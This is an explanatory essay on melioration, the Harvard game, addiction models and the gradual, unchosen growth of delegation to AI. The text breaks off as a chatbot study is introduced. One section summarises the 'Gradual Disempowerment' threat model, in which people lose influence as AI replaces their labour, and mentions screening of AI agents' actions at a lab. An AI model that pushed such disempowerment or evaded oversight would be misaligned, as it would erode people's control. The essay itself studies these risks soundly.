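# Melioration, the Primrose Path and the Tyranny of Small Decisions in Delegating to AI

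## How a level of delegation can go unchosen

People and organizations usually hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) a piece at a time. Suppose an office worker starts letting an AI assistant draft email replies in January, because editing a draft is quicker than writing from scratch. By March the worker has approved weeks of meeting confirmations and thank-you notes without changing a word, and lets the assistant send these routine replies itself. In June the worker lets it decide which messages deserve an answer, because sorting the inbox has become the slowest part of the morning. The worker had a sensible reason for each decision, but never decided that AI should run most of the correspondence, as it now does.

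Scholars described this pattern long before AI assistants existed. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied it in laboratory games played for money, the economist Alfred Kahn in the loss of a passenger railway, and the philosopher Warren Quinn in an imaginary person who is paid to accept a long series of increases in pain, each too small to feel. Later researchers have tested some of these ideas on people who use AI. Where they haven't, applying the ideas to AI is an analogy and deserves less trust.

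### Measuring the total

A delegation level is the share of a person's or organization's tasks or decisions that AI carries out over a given period. The office worker has three kinds of task: deciding whether a message needs a reply, writing the reply, and sending it. With 50 messages to decide on and 40 replies to write and send, a day has 130 tasks. If AI writes every draft, the delegation level is 40 out of 130, or about 31%. If 25 of the replies are routine and the AI sends those too, the level rises to 65 out of 130, or 50%. If it then also decides which messages need replies, the level is 115 out of 130, or about 88%, and the worker's only remaining task is to send the other 15 replies, perhaps after reading them.

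The number is crude because it weighs every task the same, and counting hours or treating the checking of drafts as a task would change it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work. One of the features it uses to sort tasks is reversibility, and one of its examples is email. A person can undo a draft but not a sent message, so sending calls for stricter safeguards. By that standard the March step, which added only 19 points to the worker's total, was a bigger handover than the January step, which added 31. Another feature is verifiability, meaning how hard it is to check the result. The worker can check a draft by reading it, but can check which messages the assistant judged not worth answering only by going back through the inbox, which is the job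 the worker has just delegated.

### Costs that fall on the chooser

In economics, an externality is an effect of one person's action on somebody else, such as smoke from a factory, that the person acting has no reason to take into account. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, applied the idea to a single person. They used the word internality for an effect of a person's choice on that same person's later payoffs that the person ignores or underweights.

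Their everyday example is the workaholic, who gives too little weight to what habitual extra hours do to family life and friendships. As evenings at home become less pleasant, work looks better by comparison, so the person works still more. Something similar could happen to the office worker. After a summer without reading the inbox, the worker has lost track of most conversations. Answering by hand takes longer in September than it did in January, so the assistant's advantage has grown although the assistant is no better. This is a conjecture, since Herrnstein and colleagues had no data on email and offered the workaholic only as an illustration. They also pointed out that people often do take such effects into account, as when they fast during the day to enjoy dinner more.

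Melioration is always choosing the option with the greater immediate reward, while ignoring how the choice changes later rewards. It goes naturally with the local frame, in which a person judges only the next choice. The worker did this in January, March and June, asking questions such as whether a draft is better than a blank screen or whether a thank-you note needs a second look. In the global frame, a person judges whole patterns of choices, which here means comparing a month at a delegation level of zero with months at 31%, 50% and 88%. The worker's three careful local judgments don't add up to a global one, because nobody has yet compared the months.

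It would be unfair to blame this on laziness. The local question is easy because everything needed to answer it is on the screen. To answer the global one, the worker would have to know what each kind of month is like after its effects have settled, including kinds the worker has never experienced.

### Three senses of "unchosen"

The simplest way for a delegation level to go unchosen is for nobody to consider it as a whole. The office worker is in this position in June and would have to guess the percentage if asked. This is not necessarily a problem. Few people ever decided what share of their meals to eat in restaurants, and most of them do not mind. Anyone who wants a remedy can easily work out the percentage and look at it.

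A person can consider the total and still misjudge it. A more deliberate worker might decide in January that AI should handle nearly nine-tenths of the mail, expecting a weekly summary to be enough to keep track of which customers are unhappy. If the summary then misses most of them, the worker has chosen a total, but on a mistaken expectation of its effects. Herrnstein and colleagues list two failures of this sort, which they call cognitive. A person may be unaware of an indirect consequence, or may know about it but fail to see what it implies for the best course of action. In the second case, the person can have all the facts and still settle on the wrong mix.

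A worker may also see the 88%, understand its consequences, say that it is too much, and still carry on. Herrnstein and colleagues call the reasons for this motivational, and the best known is that people discount the future. Their workaholic may know about the overwork and find it irresistible. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that choices spread over time can be predictably worse, by the person's own preferences, than they might be. Their examples include how often people exercise, how much they save and how hard they work as freelancers. They observed that people's complaints about their own choices seem to cluster in these areas, such as working too much, exercising too little and overspending. A delegation level is similar because it builds up from many small handovers.

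Complaints are weak evidence, though. Someone who grumbles about long hours may turn down shorter ones at lower pay, in which case they dislike the terms but would still choose the long hours. A better test is endorsement, meaning whether a person approves of their delegation level when they see it as a whole, with its drawbacks and alternatives. A worker who never thought about the total may be delighted on seeing it, so a level can be unchosen and still be fine. Another person may deliberately hand over everything at once and regret it. The result of this test may depend on when one asks. After a year with the assistant, someone who used to be good at handling their inbox may see doing it by hand as drudgery, and their approval could then be a product of the delegation rather than an independent check on it.

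### A total that moved fast

In real organizations, the total share of work delegated to AI can also change within months. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, 2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Most organizations could not produce such a figure because nobody tracks who or what did each piece of work.

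The scale behind the 26% figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research. It argued that forecasters rely too much on things that are easy to measure, when they should be asking how close AI is to doing the research itself. (O\*NET is a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks.) A Reuters story that the Utah news site KSL carried as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the starting point as 1% in March, a small discrepancy that hardly changes the slope. It also reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and did none of it fully autonomously. So one company's delegation level in one month was zero, 26% or over 90%, depending on how much of a task AI must do to count as having carried it out.

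The estimate illustrates how quickly delegation can increase, but it is not evidence that anybody at Anthropic finds the total unwanted. Anthropic measured and published the total, so it has at least looked at it as a whole, though only after most of the rise. It also said it would expect its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development. This suggests that the level of delegation depends partly on what rivals are doing, though the company did not say whether the share of AI-led work would rise or fall.

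The same disclosure shows both the local frame and the global frame. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to KSL, the company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or upwards of 21,000. This kind of screening can stop a dangerous command, but it can't show whether 26% is the right share, since every action that goes into the 26% could pass.

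### Why obedience does not limit the total

An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its user wants. Much of the work on AI safety aims at something like this, with good reason, since an assistant that pursued other ends would be dangerous. The assistant in the office was aligned in this sense, since it drafted, sent and sorted email when the worker asked it to. But an assistant that carries out every handover its user requests does not limit how much the user hands over in total.

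Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organizations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. In current AI systems, they write, training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with any request that does not trigger a hard violation. They want agents that can step outside the zone when a request is ambiguous in its context, and then challenge the person or ask for confirmation. Such agents would catch many mistakes, but probably not the office worker's drift, because none of the worker's requests was ambiguous.

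One could answer that an assistant trying to do what its user *really* wants would point out, unprompted, how much the user is delegating. That depends on what "wants" covers. If it covers only the present request, intent alignment doesn't address the total amount of delegation. If it also covers what the user would approve of on reflection, an assistant that let delegation rise past that level without mentioning it would not be fully aligned. This broader reading is attractive but hard to act on, because a user who has never considered the total has no view of it for the assistant to follow. The assistant would have to guess or ask.

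The best-known version of this worry for whole societies is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or a plot among machines. On its account, institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and spend money, but also because institutions need human labor and thought to function. As AI replaces that labor and thought, institutions would face much less pressure to treat people well. The paper therefore concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent this loss of influence.

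This mechanism overlaps with the office worker's, but the worker could stop tomorrow without hurting anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose out to firms that give it up. Its managers could therefore see how much they delegate in total, dislike it, and still be unable to reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a loop much like the workaholic's, in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a skill invest less in learning it, making the takeover more necessary.

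All this is an argument about a possible future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, along with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The office worker's problem does not depend on that dispute, because a person can end up with a delegation level they would reject even if the economy as a whole stays firmly under human control.

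### Four routes to an unchosen total

Sensible steps can add up to a result nobody chose in at least four ways. In one, the immediate benefit of a step hides a later loss. Herrnstein designed laboratory games with this structure, and researchers have looked for it in addiction, in the use of satellite navigation and in work done with AI assistance. In another, people judge each step separately, although the harm appears only when the steps are combined. People do this with pairs of gambles, and Quinn's imaginary sufferer does it with small increases in pain.

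Earlier steps can also make later ones more likely. Someone who has given an AI agent access to a calendar finds it a small step to add the mailbox, and a manager who has sunk money into a failing project finds it hard not to sink more. The steps may also be taken by many different people, none of whom decides on the overall outcome. Kahn's travelers each chose on the day whether to take the train to Ithaca, but nobody asked them whether the train service should exist.

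## The money machine experiments

Herrnstein's games for people grew out of a regularity in the behavior of pigeons. An animal with several sources of food tends to divide its effort so that every source it keeps using gives the same return per unit of effort. This is the matching law. Herrnstein wrote in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) that several hundred experiments, most on animals and some on people, roughly fit it. He explained the division by melioration, in which an animal keeps shifting its effort toward whichever source gives a better return. It stops only when the returns are equal or it has dropped every source but one.

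Some sources have rate-dependent returns, meaning that the payoff rises or falls with how often the animal has chosen them lately. With such sources, an animal that settles where returns are equal can earn less than it could have. In an experiment by Herrnstein and Gene Heyman, pigeons chose between two sources that delivered bits of food at irregular intervals. The clock behind one source ran only while the bird was working there. The clock behind the other ran all the time, and any food that had come due waited for the bird's next visit. The best plan was to work mainly at the first source and check the second now and then. Two of the birds started one stage of the experiment earning close to the maximum, spending a quarter of their time or less at the second source. Over several weeks of daily sessions they drifted toward it, and their food intake fell by more than a third. Over the whole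 experiment, the pigeons earned less than they would have by choosing at random.

Herrnstein found the same habit in people by asking them about tennis. In his example, an opponent has come to the net, and the player can either lob the ball over the opponent's head or hit a passing shot. Both shots work better as a surprise, especially the lob. A lob wins the point 90% of the time when the opponent does not expect it at all and 10% when the opponent fully expects it. For a passing shot, the figures are 40% and 30%. Almost everyone who answered proposed using whichever shot was working better and switching when the other overtook it.

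That policy settles at about two lobs in every three shots, where both shots win about 37% of the time. The best mix, about 40% lobs, wins nearly 44% of points. To keep to it, the player must keep hitting passing shots that win 34% of the time while lobs win 58%. Nobody had spotted this unprompted, and many people were still puzzled after Herrnstein explained it. These were informal conversations, so they show how people reason about the problem, not how well tennis players do.

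### The Harvard game

In the tennis riddle, both shots stay in use. Herrnstein and others also built games that set melioration as sharply as possible against maximization, which means choosing the mix of options that yields the most over the whole period. In the best known, now called the Harvard game, a player presses one of two buttons several hundred times and may win a little money each time. One button, here called the tempting one, always offers better odds on the next press, but each press of it lowers the odds on both buttons for a while. The other, here called the patient one, always offers worse odds on the next press but doesn't lower later odds.

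Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, set the odds with two formulas. Let *h* be the share of the player's last ten choices that went to the tempting button. Pressing the tempting button wins two cents with probability *Ah* + *B* + *C*, and pressing the patient button wins the same amount with probability *Ah* + *B*, where *A* = −2/3, *B* = 2/3 and *C* = 1/3. *C* is the tempting button's immediate advantage, which doesn't depend on past choices. *A* lowers the odds on both buttons the more the player has recently pressed the tempting one.

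| Share of the last ten choices that were tempting (*h*) | Chance of winning with the tempting button | Chance of winning with the patient button | Average for a player who keeps to this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In every row the tempting button beats the patient one by 1/3. The average nevertheless gets worse from each row to the next.

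For a player who has pressed only the patient button for some time, one press of the tempting button raises the chance of winning from 2/3 to certainty. But that press then counts among the last ten choices for each of the next ten presses, and it lowers the chance of winning on each by 1/15, whichever button the player chooses. On average, the player therefore gains a third of a prize at once and loses two-thirds of a prize over the next ten presses.

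The average in the last column follows from the formulas. A player who keeps *h* steady presses the tempting button a share *h* of the time and the patient button the rest of the time, so the average chance of winning is

*h*(*Ah* + *B* + *C*) + (1 − *h*)(*Ah* + *B*) = *B* + (*A* + *C*)*h*.

With the numbers above, the average is 2/3 − *h*/3, which falls from 2/3 for a player who never presses the tempting button to 1/3 for one who always does. The tempting button is a trap when *A* + *C* is negative, meaning that the later cost (2/3 here) exceeds the present gain (1/3). If the later cost were only 1/4, the average would rise with *h*, and the player should press the tempting button every time. A player can't tell which of these two games they are in by comparing the buttons on a single press, because the tempting button is ahead by 1/3 in both.

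Leaving the trap is hard as well. After ten tempting presses in a row, the first press of the patient button cannot win at all. If the player sticks with it, the odds rise by 1/15 with each press. They reach the 1/3 that the player gave up only on the sixth press, and total expected winnings draw level only on the eleventh. Over ten presses the switch is a losing move, with 3 expected wins against 3.3 for staying put. Over twenty it is clearly better, with about 9.7 against 6.7. A player who tries the patient button five times to see what happens will get nothing but discouragement from it. (For the last five presses of the game the tempting button really is better, because most of its cost would fall after the game is over.)

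### What people did

The earliest version for people, which Herrnstein and colleagues date to 1986, varied waiting time instead of odds. Every press earned two cents, and then the player had to wait before pressing again. The wait was always two seconds shorter after the tempting key than after the patient key, but both waits grew with the share of tempting presses among the last ten choices. A player who always pressed the patient key waited four seconds each time, and one who always pressed the tempting key waited six. Players had 100 practice choices and then ten minutes to earn money. If pressing took no time, ten minutes allowed about 150 choices on the patient key or 100 on the tempting one, so pure melioration, which meant always pressing the tempting key, earned 67% of the maximum.

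None of the 17 players maximized. All but one pressed the tempting key more often than the other, and more than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times in ten. Some played several sessions, and Herrnstein saw no systematic change in their choices. He tried the game himself and thought that a two-second difference was hard to ignore. Players sometimes sensed that their choices affected the waits, but they did not know how to interpret this.

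In the 1993 experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues showed people a "money machine" on a computer screen, with a coin hopper on each side. Pressing an arrow key dropped a coin from the hopper on that side. People earned roughly $10 for a session of an hour or less, and someone who consistently maximized typically earned about 50% more than someone who consistently meliorated. The researchers then varied the machine to find out what makes people notice the effect of their own choices.

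The researchers varied the averaging window, the number of past choices that affect the present payoff. A longer window spreads the same total loss from a choice over more later choices, so each reduction is harder to notice. One experiment had 64 players and payoffs loosely modeled on the workaholic's evenings, and a score of 1 meant the ideal mix of choices. Players averaged 0.81 with a window of 6 and 0.67 with a window of 20. This experiment was fairly easy, and most players got much of the way to the best mix. In a harder version with 16 players, first-round scores were 0.53 with the shorter window and 0.27 with the longer one, but the gap had closed by the second round.

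The form of the payment mattered even more. In a third experiment, with 44 players and a window of 10, the two options had the same parallel structure as in the Harvard game. One group's choices changed how long each coin took to fall, while the other's changed how many cents the coin was worth, which the machine displayed. Players chose the tempting option nearly 80% of the time when their choices affected the delay, but only about 30% when they affected the coin's value. The delay is harder to track because players must judge for themselves whether each wait was longer than the last, whereas they can see the number of cents shrink on the screen.

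Delays may also tempt people in a way that numbers do not, because people dislike waiting. Herrnstein and colleagues tested this by making every falling coin a loss for part of the session, so that players did best by making the coins fall slowly. Impatience to see a coin land would have hurt players in the ordinary game but helped them in this one, because choosing the quicker coin each time led to slower coins overall. Players did slightly better when they were losing coins, by a margin just short of statistical significance, so impatience seems to explain only a small part of the behavior. Shortening the window from 10 choices to 3 had a much larger effect, but players still came nowhere near the maximum, even though the whole relevant past was then only about 15 seconds long.

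### Hints and forecasts

Players had trouble discovering for themselves that their choices could slow later payoffs, so in the last of the 1993 experiments the researchers told some of them. Thirty-six people played the delay version in three groups of 12. One group received no hint. Another group's instructions added that repeatedly choosing one side might speed up or slow down the payoffs from both. The third group received a strong hint that identified which side would speed up both payoffs if chosen repeatedly and which would slow them down.

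In the final third of the session, people chose the tempting side 86% of the time with no hint, 73% with the medium hint and 40% with the strong one. Nobody came close to maximizing without a hint, and only one person did with the medium hint. With the strong hint, 3 of the 12 came close, 2 still meliorated and the rest fell in between. The medium hint also wore off as people gained experience with the machine. That group had chosen the tempting side 58% of the time over the first two-thirds of the session, before rising to 73%.

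When the researchers asked people why they had gone against the instructions, some had no clear answer. Others said they hadn't fully believed the hint, or had come to doubt it because of what they saw on the screen. Several people in the two hint groups who had often chosen badly could state a reasonable version of the best rule afterward. The researchers disagreed about whether this pointed to a failure of understanding or of motivation.

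Part of the answer may be that even the strong hint, in terms of the Harvard game, told players only that *A* was negative, not whether the later loss was larger than the present gain. A player who fully believed the hint could still reasonably wonder whether saving two seconds on each choice was worth the slowdown.

Neth and colleagues tried telling people how much they were losing. Their 30 students each made 800 choices with the odds described above, so a student who always pressed the patient button could expect to win $10.67, and one who always pressed the tempting button could expect $5.33. Ten students saw only their winnings. The other twenty also saw a message after every ten choices, comparing their expected winnings if they carried on as they were with those from the best strategy. The forecast covered the next 20 choices for half of these students and the rest of the session for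 the other half.

Average winnings were $7.27 without forecasts, $7.81 with the short forecast and $8.18 with the long one. The differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Over the whole session, 20 of the 30 students favored the tempting button by more than chance would produce, and only 6 favored the patient one. Of those 6, one saw no forecast, two saw the short forecast and three saw the long one. That pattern is suggestive, but with ten students in each group it is weak evidence that the forecasts helped. Students who found the patient strategy rarely went back to the tempting button.

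Unlike the 1993 hints, these messages told students how much money they were missing but not which button would recover it. An earlier attempt by the same researchers had gone no better. In *Melioration Despite More Information* (2005), Neth, Sims and Gray told 22 students after every 10 or every 100 choices how much they could have won by playing well, and 19 of them still showed a clear bias toward the tempting button. More frequent messages made students switch buttons more often, although the best plan in the game is to stop switching.

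### When people find the better button

People do not always meliorate. Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice*, ran four experiments on this kind of choice. When the tempting option lowered the size of later payoffs, people chose the option that was better overall. When it lowered the probability of later payoffs, they meliorated, but a period of practice without rewards overcame this. The first result fits the money machine, where people did better with coin values than with delays. People can see a smaller payoff on the next press, but they need dozens of presses to notice a drop in probability from 60% to 53%.

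Tunney and Shanks also found that people learned to choose well when they had regular feedback about the best possible result and around 1,000 choices to learn from. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the two feedback experiments by Neth and colleagues, which had 500 and 800 choices. The extra choices may explain some of the difference, but this kind of feedback evidently doesn't reliably help people choose well.

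A more reliable method is to separate the present gain from the later loss so that players can see each one. In *Melioration behaviour in the Harvard game is reduced* (2009), Stillwell and Tunney changed the game so that the tempting option gave more points at once but used up the session faster, leaving fewer chances to earn. Players then learned to prefer the patient option, and even to switch to the tempting one near the end of a session, when the later loss no longer mattered. Stillwell and Tunney concluded that people usually fail because it is hard to learn how the payoffs work, not because an immediate reward lures them.

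*Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) reports a further experiment that looked more closely at what successful players know. Its 49 participants played eight sessions, each with a budget of 150 "game units". The tempting button always gave 10 points and the patient one 5, but pressing the tempting button made later choices use up more units. Always pressing the patient button earned 750 points in a session, compared with 530 for always pressing the tempting one. Players moved steadily toward the patient button over the eight sessions, and those paid according to their points did no better than those paid a flat £4.

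Between sessions, the researchers asked players to predict the results of various choices. The successful players knew which button made the next choice more expensive and which made it cheaper, but they did not fully understand how the cost depended on their last ten choices. This is encouraging, since it suggests that a person can avoid such a trap with only a rough sense of whether each option raises or lowers later payoffs.

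Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2018) found in *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* that the arrangement of the information also matters. They had 141 students each make 100 choices in a close relative of the Harvard game. In this version, a player who meliorated would end up choosing the tempting button about three-quarters of the time, while the best strategy was never to choose it. One group saw only the latest score, and a second also saw their last 20 choices and scores in order. Nearly 60% of the students in each of these groups meliorated. A third group saw past scores sorted by button, which made it easy to see one button's payoffs falling and the other's rising. Only about 25% of that group meliorated, and about 55% adopted the best strategy.

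The second and third groups had much the same information, so the benefit came from being able to see the trend for each option. The tendency to meliorate therefore appeared again in a recent and fairly large sample, and a better display again weakened it. But each person made only 100 choices, so the experiment cannot show whether the students without the sorted display would eventually have caught up.

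### Would a rational player do better?

Sims, Neth and colleagues argued in *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013) that the usual reading of these results, that people are short-sighted, judges players by what the experimenter knows. They used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where the person does not. The experimenter knows the formulas and sees somebody choosing badly under risk, but the player is choosing under uncertainty and has to discover how two unlabeled buttons work.

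The researchers first had 12 students play 800 rounds with the same odds as in the 2006 study. Seven favored the tempting button and three the patient one, and on average they earned $7.72. The researchers then built a rational learner, a statistical model that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has none of the limits of human memory or attention. It starts out not knowing how many past choices, from zero to ten, affect the payoff. It also has to work out which histories are equivalent, since there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices on two buttons and the player isn't told that only the number of tempting choices matters. It then has to estimate the odds for each kind of history.

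Sims and colleagues gave this learner each student's choices and results, and worked out what it would conclude. After about 200 choices, the most likely hypothesis was still the simplest one, that past choices made no difference, and a student who believed that would do best to press the tempting button. After 400 choices, the evidence that about half of the students had seen still wrongly suggested that the tempting strategy was best over the long run and the patient strategy worst. For most of the session, students whose evidence was more favorable to the patient button went on to press it more.

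One objection is that students largely created their own evidence. Someone who rarely presses the patient button learns little about it, so calling the choice rational in light of that evidence is nearly circular. To address this, Sims and colleagues had 24 simulated learners play the game themselves, trying different strategies and aiming for long-run winnings. These learners also settled on a mix that favored the tempting button.

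By one calculation, a learner that picked buttons at random would need more than 20,000 choices, or close to 24 hours in the laboratory, to discover that the patient button was better. Random choices keep the learner near the middle of the range, where the odds change little from one choice to the next. The last ten presses are all on the patient button only about once in every thousand presses. Pressing the patient button three-quarters of the time does not solve the problem, because the tempting button then pays at close to its best when the learner does try it.

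Choosing in long runs helps. A learner that repeated its last choice three times out of four could build an accurate picture of the game in about the time the students had. Players get no hint to do this, but the two students who settled firmly on the patient button may have done so because they tend to stick with one thing for a while. Shortening the window from ten choices to five also made learning about a hundred times faster, which fits the money machine results.

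How much this proves depends on what the rational learner assumes at the start. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that other starting assumptions would give faster or slower learning. For example, people tend to expect straight-line relationships, which would be an advantage in this game. The instructions also told the students they could win up to about $11, which is not among the model's starting assumptions. A student on course for $7 therefore had good reason to look for something better. The model does not show how a fully rational player would have searched, because the researchers found that problem too large to compute and gave the learner a rule of thumb instead.

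Herrnstein answered a similar defense in 1990, when people told him that his games were too complicated for the natural tendency to maximize to show itself. He replied that, if so, the tendency must be fragile, because few decisions in ordinary life are any simpler. His reply also has some force against Sims and colleagues, because if a game with two buttons and a memory of ten choices is too hard for a perfect reasoner to learn, people outside the laboratory will often face harder problems. But the reply no longer supports the charge of irrationality. Sims and colleagues also limit their own claim. They note that many smokers know what smoking does to their health, so a result about players who do not know the consequences of their choices does not show whether smoking is rational.

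On their account, people who end up pressing the tempting button need not be impulsive or foolish. The 12 students still earned about 28% less than they would have with the patient button, however well they reasoned. Telling people to show more self-control might not help, because it assumes they already know which button is better. A player who doesn't know needs to see how each option's payoffs change over time, or to stay with the other button long enough for its odds to recover.

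In their 2005 paper, Neth and colleagues suggested, without data, that spell checkers and other software assistance might attract people in the same way while their ability to manage without it declines. If they were right, a morning without the software would be as misleading a test as five presses of the patient button.

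## Addiction as a series of locally better choices

A player who chooses the tempting button in the Harvard game loses a few dollars. Herrnstein and Prelec thought that payoffs with a similar structure could explain drug addiction. *A Theory of Addiction* (1992) describes the primrose path, a pattern in which a person picks the better option at every step, ends up using it exclusively, and gets a worse total.

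On their account, a drug becomes less rewarding the more a person has used it lately, because the body develops tolerance. Using the drug also makes the alternatives worse, as when heavy drinking damages a marriage or gets someone fired. Yet at each moment the drug remains the better of the two options, however poor both have become. Gene Heyman, who ran the pigeon experiment with Herrnstein, argued in *Resolving the contradictions of addiction* (1996) that the habit can persist as the drug's appeal declines, because how often people do something depends on its value relative to the alternatives. An activity can therefore become more frequent while getting worse, as long as it makes the alternatives worse too.

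### One drink or the whole evening

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction*, set out a model that he called identical in form to Herrnstein and Prelec's. He illustrated it with a host who keeps offering brandy after dinner. At each offer, one guest values a brandy more than going without. If the guest thinks about one drink at a time, they will keep accepting until they are too drunk to accept another. But the guest's family will disown anyone who comes home drunk again, so even the first glass is a mistake. If the guest thinks about the whole evening, they will take none, though the brandy and their tastes are the same.

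Most drug use falls between never and always. In Heyman's next case, a person who compares the options at each choice ends up choosing the drug about 80% of the time, while a person who compares whole bundles of choices chooses it about 18% of the time. Heyman drew this case with curves, but straight lines and invented numbers give the same percentages. If *x* is the share of recent choices that went to the drug, the drug is worth 80 − 72*x* and the alternative 40 − 22*x*.

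| Share of recent choices that went to the drug (*x*) | Value of the drug | Value of the alternative | Average for a person who keeps to this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 18% | 67 | 36 | 41.6 |
| 50% | 44 | 29 | 36.5 |
| 80% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Someone who has never used the drug compares its value of 80 with the alternative's 40 and takes it. The drug then loses value quickly, but it is still worth more than the alternative until it accounts for 80% of recent choices. Beyond that point the alternative is better, so a person who judges choice by choice settles at 80%, with an average of 22.4, little more than half of what abstaining would have given. The average in the last column is 40 + 18*x* − 50*x*², which is highest when *x* is 18%.

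The damage to the alternative causes much of the escalation. If the alternative had kept its value of 40, the drug would have lost its advantage at about 56%. The rise from there to 80% happens without the drug becoming any more attractive.

Heyman then replaced the ordinary alternative with a highly valued one that becomes more rewarding the more a person does it, as a hobby does for an enthusiast. With this alternative, drug use stays moderate, and judging choice by choice gives nearly the same result as judging whole bundles. In the invented example, even if the alternative stayed at 70 whatever the person did, the drug would stop being the better choice once it made up about 14% of choices. The ideal share would be 7%, but the average there would be only about a third of a point higher than at 14%. So whether use escalates may depend largely on the person's alternatives. Heyman adds that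 people also differ in how well they can take advantage of a good alternative.

### Do addicts quit?

If addiction comes from ordinary choice, addicts should respond to changes in what they stand to gain or lose. Heyman reported that they do. Most people who have been addicted to illegal drugs no longer meet the diagnostic criteria by about age 30, and about 80% no longer do by about age 42. Most of those who recover have not had treatment. Quitting is associated with money worries, fear of jail, family pressure and the wish to be a better parent. Heyman pointed out that such concerns do little to cure diabetes or Alzheimer's disease.

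He also fitted curves to the largest US survey of addictive disorders. In any given year, about 16% of the people still dependent on cocaine stopped being dependent, compared with 12% for marijuana and 5% for alcohol. These rates stayed the same however long people had been dependent. If drugs gradually destroyed the ability to stop, long-term users should have quit less often. However, the survey relied on people's memories of when their dependence began and ended, and it could not interview anyone who had died from drug use.

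An animal experiment supports the model's claim about alternatives. Serge Ahmed and colleagues had rats choose between cocaine and saccharin, a sweetener, before and after letting them take large amounts of cocaine for weeks. The rats typically chose saccharin more than 75% of the time in both periods. When the researchers made saccharin slower and harder to get, the rats chose cocaine more often, but never more than half the time.

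### Rival theories

Heyman's evidence counts against the idea that addicts cannot respond to consequences. It does not settle which theory of choice is right, because several are consistent with addicts responding to prices and threats.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addiction can be rational, with users taking into account how each dose will affect their enjoyment of later ones. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* (2013) explains that, in this theory, taking the drug is partly an investment, and for some people the best plan is to increase consumption gradually. The theory predicts that users will cut back now if they expect the drug to become more expensive later, whereas a person who only compares the options in front of them would ignore a future price. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, cite evidence that users do cut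 back in advance. The theory is less able to explain why some people deliberately restrict their own future choices, such as drinkers who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that neither rational planning nor ignorance of the consequences can explain experienced addicts, who often struggle to quit and relapse knowing what will follow. This is also a problem for the primrose path as an explanation, at least when it assumes that the person does not see where the path leads. *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses* (Ainslie, 2010) attributes relapse to hyperbolic discounting. A reward worth *V* if it comes now is valued at *V*/(1 + *kD*) if it comes after a delay *D*, where *k* measures impatience.

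Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and a person must choose between a reward worth 10 on Friday and one worth 18 on the following Monday. Ten days before Friday, the rewards are worth about 0.9 and 1.3, so the person plans to wait for Monday. On Friday they are worth 10 and 4.5, and the person takes the smaller one. The preference reverses a little under three days before Friday, though only the date has changed. If a reward lost the same proportion of its value with each day of delay, as standard economics assumes, the ranking would never reverse. In one experiment, students who wanted relief from an irritating noise preferred a short break now to a longer one later. When both breaks were delayed by another 15 seconds, they preferred the longer one.

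Ainslie acknowledges that the formula alone does not explain why a drug scene on television can set off a craving when the drug is no closer than before. Bernheim and Rangel built their theory around such reminders. Familiar places and smells can put users into a "hot" state, in which they take the drug regardless of what they would prefer on reflection. Past use makes this state more likely. In the "cold" state, they weigh everything, including the risk of a hot state later. Bernheim and Rangel note that American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often after returning home than other young male addicts, plausibly because they met fewer reminders of the drug.

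The theories differ most clearly on what would happen if heavy users saw their whole pattern of use, including its consequences and the alternatives. A rational addict would approve and carry on. Someone who had judged each choice separately, without seeing where the choices led, would change the pattern. A hyperbolic discounter would resolve to stop, then give in when the drug was close, unless something prevented it. A person prone to hot states would hold off until the next strong reminder of the drug, and moving to another town might help them more than information would.

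Smokers look more like the last two. According to figures that Bernheim and Rangel collected, 70% of American smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day trying to, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. Heyman describes relapse as a slip from the global frame back into the local one, but this doesn't explain what causes the slip.

### Testing the model on chatbots

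*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on whether a chatbot loses value with use, as a drug does. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, and assigned people to versions at random.

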